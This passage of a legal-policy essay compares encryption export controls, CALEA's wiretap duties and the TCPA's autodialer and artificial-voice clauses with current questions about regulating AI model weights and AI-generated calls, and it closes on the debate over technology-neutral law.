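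Foreign users could add stronger software, but most people keep whatever their browser came with. Some companies also sold the weaker version everywhere to avoid maintaining two. For years, American spies could read some traffic that better default settings would have hidden. The amount of useful intelligence this produced remains secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the delay was justified.

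The export rules also harmed ordinary users. Fletcher pointed out that credit card numbers and private e-mails were easy to intercept, and that encryption could restore some of the privacy people had lost. Some software still supported the weak export settings after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make some browsers and websites use those settings, and then break the encryption.

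### Model weights and source code

Model weights, like encryption software, are files that people can easily copy. The United States briefly planned to control the export of some weights under a rule issued in January 2025. That rule exempted published weights, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, and that current export rules still exempt software that is already widely distributed.

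Making and running a large model takes far more resources than writing Snuffle did. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*. Even at 4 bits per weight, it would fill the memory of 25 of the gaming cards described earlier. Printing the weights at 1,000 numbers to a page would take 1.6 billion pages, so nobody is likely to export a large model as a book.

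Few organisations can train such a model, so governments have fewer developers to deal with before a release. But the US government can regulate only some of them. In the 1990s American companies made the leading browsers and operating systems, so American rules could weaken the default encryption for users around the world. Today the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which don't need an American licence to publish them.

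### Whether weights are speech

American law protects source code partly because people write it for one another to read. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), Alan Rozenshtein argues that this reasoning doesn't extend to weights, because even an expert can't learn much from the numbers without running the model or analysing it with other software. He adds that almost any object can teach people something about itself, but that doesn't make it speech. He borrows the example of a padlock from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, since handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works.

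Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. A ban on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using models at all, much as a ban on selling a video game would. Someone might also publish weights mainly as a protest against AI regulation. Bernstein's political purpose gave him a similar argument. Rozenshtein thinks the government could still win such a case if it had an important reason unrelated to the message and restricted no more speech than necessary.

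Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also consider model weights closer to object code, but think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models. They favour restrictions on dangerous AI and wrote partly to help such laws survive in court. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also treat sharing weights as conduct rather than speech.

If the law protected the publication of algorithms but not weights, a government could have more power over AI than it had over encryption. Anyone with Schneier's source code and an ordinary computer could produce a working program in minutes, but someone with the code for training a large model would still need the data and an enormous amount of computing power. A government could therefore let researchers publish their methods and still slow the spread of finished models.

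The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, opposes such restrictions. It argues that limits on AI models raise the same free speech concerns as the old encryption rules, and that depriving the public of the best AI would not make people safer. This argument may be strongest for researchers who publish weights so that others can study them, since a paper about a model can't replace the model.

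No court has settled the question, but a recent case about guns offers some guidance. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making firearms with a 3D printer, challenged a New Jersey law that restricts their distribution. The Third Circuit Court of Appeals ruled against the company in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code. To decide whether code is covered, courts must consider what kind of code it is, who uses it to communicate with whom, and for what purpose. The company lost because it had not explained its files in enough detail for the court to apply this test.

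Under Krause's approach, the same weights might count as speech when one researcher sends them to another to examine, but not when a company distributes them to run a chatbot. The test would be hard to apply to a developer who publishes weights for everyone, because the release serves both purposes.

The Supreme Court may still take up the issue. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked it to decide whether code that communicates something must show any further sign of expressiveness to be protected. Edwards (2026) reported in September that the justices had ordered New Jersey to respond, in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 raised a different question, because Anthropic had never offered to publish their weights.

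## Two telephone laws after calling moved to software

In 1994 Congress required telephone companies to keep their networks open to court-ordered wiretaps. Like export controls and the Clipper chip, the law was a response to the fear that digital technology would end wiretapping. Three years earlier Congress had passed a law against automated calls. It wrote both laws for the telephone network of the early 1990s, but people now make many calls with software over the internet. The wiretap law has a clause that lets a regulator extend it to new services. The law on automated calls has two main clauses, and one has lasted much better than the other.

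### The duty to keep wiretaps possible

On the old network, investigators could listen to a call by finding the copper wires that led to someone's home. Digital networks made this much harder. The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), known as CALEA, therefore requires telecommunications carriers to design their systems so that, when investigators have a court order or other lawful authority, the carrier can:

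1. isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them as they happen, without including anyone else's;
2. supply the information that identifies where each call comes from and goes to;
3. deliver both to a place outside the carrier's premises;
4. do all this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of other people's communications.

The police's power to wiretap comes from other statutes, and CALEA doesn't add to it. Nor does CALEA let them dictate the design of a network or forbid a new feature. A carrier has to decrypt what a customer has encrypted only if the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it.

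The duty does not apply to information services, which let people store, process or retrieve information "via telecommunications". The definition expressly includes electronic messaging. In 1994 these services were fairly easy to distinguish from telephone service, because a telephone company carried the call and a separate online service stored the e-mail that a customer dialled in to collect.

Congress expected other companies to start doing the telephone company's job. The "substantial replacement" clause lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, treat a company as a carrier. To qualify, the company must provide switching or transmission, its service must replace "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service", and treating it as a carrier must be in the public interest.

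### How the FCC reached broadband

The FCC had never used this clause when the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked it in 2004 to bring broadband and internet calling under CALEA. It agreed the following year and explained its reasoning on each condition in *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005).

In 1994 "switching" usually meant connecting a dedicated circuit between two callers. The FCC read the word to include routers, which direct packets of data, because under the older meaning the agency could not have extended the law to newer technology at all.

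The FCC asked whether a new service replaced a significant function of an individual subscriber's old telephone line. Some companies had argued that a service could not be a substantial replacement until a large part of the public had adopted it. In 1994, the telephone line carried calls and connected computers to the internet by dial-up, functions that internet calling and broadband later replaced.

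The FCC argued that covering every broadband company would serve the public interest by treating competitors alike and stopping criminals from moving to less regulated services. It gave the companies until 14 May 2007 to comply.

The FCC also needed a test for internet calling that companies could apply. It first proposed separating "managed" from "non-managed" services, but abandoned this as unworkable and instead covered services whose users can both call ordinary telephone numbers and receive calls from them. The duty applies to all calls on such a service, even those that never use the telephone network.

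Broadband was harder to fit into the law, because a broadband company may also store e-mail and host websites. The FCC applied CALEA to transmission and left storage and hosting exempt. But in 2002 it had classified cable broadband as solely an information service, under a different statute that defines the term almost identically.

Universities and other groups challenged the order and lost 2–1 in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). Judge David Sentelle noted that CALEA exempts companies only "insofar as" they provide information services, so the law could cover part of a single service. He also relied on the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they preferred another.

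Judge Harry Edwards, who later wrote the ruling on music systems in cars, dissented. He argued that an information service by definition reaches its customers "via telecommunications", so the exemption would cover nothing if the FCC removed the telecommunications part. He called the FCC's account "utter gobbledygook". He agreed, though, that the clause could cover internet calling, which did exactly what telephone service did. He thought the FCC should ask Congress if it wanted a broader law.

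The Supreme Court abandoned the Chevron doctrine in 2024 but did not reopen older decisions that relied on it, so the 2006 ruling stands. To extend CALEA again, the FCC would have to persuade judges that its reading of the law was the best one. The agency might get some leeway on the findings about replacement and the public interest, because Congress expressly left those to the FCC.

### Encrypted messages and the Salt Typhoon intrusions

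Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, in which only the devices of the people talking have the keys. Congress exempted electronic messaging from CALEA, and even a carrier covered by the law has no duty to decrypt messages if it lacks the keys. A voice call between two WhatsApp users also falls outside the 2005 order, because the app can't call ordinary telephone numbers.

Investigators can still tap the suspect's broadband line, but they receive scrambled data and a record of when the phone contacted which servers. The FBI sought a broader law in the early 2010s, but Congress did not pass one. In practice, CALEA let investigators hear internet calls only where a company between the callers could listen to them.

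In autumn 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several US telephone and internet companies. In November the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said jointly that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some of the information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders. The Wall Street Journal had reported in October that the hackers might have had access to the systems carriers use for wiretaps.

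Such systems are unusually valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because a list of tapped numbers could reveal which of its spies the FBI has discovered. But the public evidence doesn't show that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. Later government advisories describe more ordinary weaknesses, including known router flaws that nobody had patched.

An earlier case in Greece is more direct evidence against built-in access. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly switched on the interception software in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges and used it to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

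A company that can't read its customers' messages has no message content for an intruder to steal. After Salt Typhoon, US cybersecurity officials advised Americans to use encrypted messaging, a kind of service that CALEA does not cover. AI providers' 30-day logs carry a similar risk of theft, although they weren't designed to give outsiders access.

CALEA has always required carriers to ensure that any interception inside their switching premises needs both lawful authority and a deliberate act by one of their employees. An agency can extend a law much faster than Congress can, but it can undo the extension just as fast. In January 2025 the FCC interpreted CALEA's requirement as a general duty to secure networks against unlawful access, then withdrew that interpretation in November, after its majority had changed.

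### The autodialer clause

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts the use of an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, or "an artificial or prerecorded voice" to call mobile phones and emergency lines without the recipient's consent. It also restricts artificial or prerecorded voice calls to home lines. Recipients can sue for $500 per unlawful call, and courts can triple this if the caller broke the law knowingly.

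An autodialer is equipment that can store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them. In 1991 a telemarketer's machine might call 555-0100, then 555-0101, and so on. It could reach an emergency line by chance or tie up every line at a business whose numbers ran in sequence. Telemarketers later found it more profitable to dial lists of real customers. The FCC and many courts responded by reading the definition broadly enough to include equipment that dialed from a list.

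The Supreme Court ended this in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). Facebook had sent Noah Duguid automated texts about logins to an account he had never opened, apparently because its database linked his number to someone's account. Duguid argued that the number-generator wording applied only to equipment that produces numbers, so a system that merely stored and dialled numbers would also count.

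Justice Sonia Sotomayor held that the phrase also applied to storing. On Duguid's reading, almost every modern mobile phone would be an autodialer, since it stores numbers and can dial them. Duguid also warned that number generators would soon be obsolete. Sotomayor replied that the Court "cannot rewrite the TCPA to update it for modern technology". Justice Clarence Thomas had asked at the hearing when judges should just call the statute "an ill fit for current technology", according to Fox Rothschild's *At what point do we simply say* (2020).

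Suppose a shop's software calls 10,000 customers from a list in one afternoon. After *Duguid*, the software is not an autodialer. If a salesperson talks to everyone who answers, neither clause applies, though other telemarketing rules may. If the customers hear a recording, the shop needs their consent under the voice clause, no matter how the software chose the numbers.

### Applying the voice clause to AI

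In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them to skip the state's primary. The FCC responded the next month with a ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). It confirmed that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the 1991 law, mainly because no person is speaking.

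Callers who use such a voice therefore need consent, unless the call is for an emergency or an exemption applies. They must also identify themselves at the start of the message and, if they are selling something, offer a way to opt out. The FCC refused to make an exception for AI that can converse as well as a live agent. It had decided in 2020 that the law covered "soundboard" calls, in which a human operator listens and picks recorded replies. Nobody who commented on the FCC's inquiry opposed its conclusions about AI.

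The voice clause applies to the caller no matter who runs the model. If the office assistant's second agent phones a baker on a mobile, it needs the baker's consent whether the voice comes from a hosted service or from open weights on a private computer. The baker may have given that consent by advertising the number for orders. The clause applies without a watermark or log, but someone still has to find the caller to enforce it. Investigators found the caller in the New Hampshire case, and the FCC fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million under separate rules against falsifying caller ID.

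### Courts after McLaughlin

The FCC's interpretations of the TCPA lost much of their authority in June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial courts don't have to follow them. The case concerned the TCPA's restriction on unsolicited advertisements sent to a "telephone facsimile machine". The FCC had decided that an online fax service was not one. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025) describes a case soon afterwards in which the court said it "must independently determine for itself" whether the FCC was right.

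Most of the resulting disagreement has been about text messages. The law lets people sue over repeated "telephone calls" to numbers on the national do-not-call list, and the FCC had long treated texts as calls. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) reported that two federal trial courts reached opposite conclusions on the same day. According to the National Law Review, a Texas court in January 2026 consulted word meanings from around 1991, found that "call" could include a text, and let a suit against a car dealer continue. Kelley Drye describes a Florida case in which the court took the opposite view. In August the Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals also held that texts are not telephone calls for this purpose, according to WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026).

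None of these rulings decided whether an AI voice is artificial. The FCC's reading of "artificial" should hold up better under independent review than its reading of "call" has, because it is close to ordinary usage. It also has some support from the Ninth Circuit, which in a 2023 case about text messages, *Trim v. Reward Zone*, described an artificial voice as including a humanlike sound "originated by artificial intelligence". Other courts can ignore this remark because it was not needed to decide the case, but it came before the FCC's ruling and so did not depend on it.

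The Ninth Circuit has since limited the clause in another way. In *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, a man had received a text with a video that played only if he pressed it. *TCPA Tracker* (2026) reports that the court treated the text as a call but ruled for the committee, because the clause governs how a caller makes or begins a call, not everything that accompanies it. On that reading, the clause still covers an AI agent that dials a number and starts talking. It is less clear whether it covers a call that a human begins and hands to an AI voice a minute later.

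A proposed class action in Texas may provide a more direct test. It accuses a Michigan law firm and two affiliates of using AI-generated calls to find clients, according to Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls*.

The FCC could also weaken the protection without changing its definition. In 2026 the conservative group Club for Growth asked the agency to let political callers use recorded or AI voices on calls to mobile phones without prior consent. The National Consumer Law Center opposed the request in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026), warning of calls that imitate recognisable voices. According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the proposal includes call limits and opt-outs and was still pending in October.

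### Should laws mention particular technologies?

Legal scholars have long debated whether laws should be technology-neutral. Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch scholar of law and technology, pointed out in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006) that people use the phrase for several aims. They may want the law to attach the same consequences to the same conduct online and offline, to avoid favouring one technology over its competitors, or to be worded so that it lasts. Koops considers neutrality a good starting point, but warns that very abstract wording leaves people unsure what the law requires. A legislature can reduce this problem by putting the general aim in a statute and the technical detail in lower-level rules that are easier to change.

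CALEA roughly follows that design, since its replacement clause is general and the FCC's test for internet calling is specific. This let the law adapt, but companies spent more than a decade unsure whether it would cover broadband, and then had a year and a half to comply. The voice clause adapted with less trouble because anyone who answers the phone can hear whether a voice is speaking, which leaves only the question of whether it belongs to a live person.

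| Rule | What brings a company or caller under it | Who can extend it | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALEA | Carrying communications, or replacing a substantial part of telephone service | The FCC, within limits, or Congress | Messaging apps, private networks and communications the carrier can't decrypt |
| TCPA, autodialer clause | Equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator | Congress | Software that dials from a list |
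| TCPA, voice clause | An artificial or prerecorded voice | Congress, with courts deciding what counts as artificial | Live callers, and perhaps voices added after a call begins |

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, puts more emphasis on whether a rule still serves its purpose. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) she distinguishes several problems that new technology can cause: a need for new rules, uncertainty about old ones, rules that cover too much or too little, and rules that become obsolete. Neutral wording helps with some of these problems, but lawmakers can't foresee every situation a law will apply to.

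Judged by her approach, the autodialer clause is better drafted than it first appears. It still prohibits machines that could block a hospital's lines, one of the harms Congress had in mind, but it no longer protects people from unwanted automated calls in general. A more neutral definition could easily have covered too much, as Duguid's did by including ordinary phones. The voice clause also covers too much, though to a lesser degree. The FCC accepts that some AI calls neither deceive nor annoy people, but its ruling treats a helpful reminder from an AI receptionist much like a sales pitch.

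In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), Paul Ohm, an American law professor, defends surveillance laws that name specific technologies. Such a law gradually stops working as people adopt a new technology, so the police have to ask for new powers and legislators have to weigh privacy again. If the wording is neutral, the government's powers can grow without that debate.

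CALEA gives Ohm considerable support. Congress never voted on whether to extend it to broadband. One FCC commissioner, Deborah Tate, insisted that reading the law "in a technology-neutral manner" did not expand it, according to RCR Wireless News' *CALEA rules for broadband Internet seem headed back to the FCC*. The law's main sponsor, Senator Patrick Leahy, disagreed, complaining that the court had stretched a law for "the telephone system of 1994" to cover the internet, according to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*. The specific exemption for messaging worked as Ohm would hope, because the FBI had to make its case to Congress and didn't succeed.

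The autodialer clause fits his theory less well. On the day of the *Duguid* ruling, the Electronic Privacy Information Center called on Congress to update the definition. *Focus Turns to Congress as Justices Narrow TCPA Liability* reports that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo quickly responded with a joint statement. Four years later, Congress had still not changed the definition. In *Facebook v. Duguid*, Svoboda, Kenneally and Kolesa (2021) also wanted a more adaptive statute, though they thought both sides had exaggerated the ruling's consequences.

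Some states passed their own laws instead. Florida passed one on automated sales calls in 2021, but *Expanding Litigation Pathways* (2024), from the Institute for Legal Reform, found that robocalls there later increased from one year to the next. The institute lobbies for businesses that face lawsuits over such calls, and the figure doesn't show how many calls Floridians would have received without the law. Legislatures can also move quickly while a subject has their attention. California's passed AB 853, which extended the state's AI marking law to download sites and cameras, before the law's original duties had begun.

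Ohm's argument was about surveillance, and the difference between the two statutes suggests why it may not apply to other laws. When a surveillance law becomes outdated, the government loses a power and has a strong reason to go back to Congress. Companies gain freedom when a consumer protection law becomes outdated, so they have good reason to leave it unchanged, and the people it protected are numerous and poorly organised. The music industry faced a similar problem with the 1992 recorder law, even though it was much better organised than people who receive unwanted calls.

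A law can also combine the two kinds of wording. Later in 2024 the FCC proposed a separate definition of "AI-generated calls" and a duty to disclose the use of AI. A definition based on current techniques might eventually fail to cover a new way of producing speech. Callers who used the new method could then avoid the duty to disclose, but they would still need consent under the 1991 clause because no person would be speaking.
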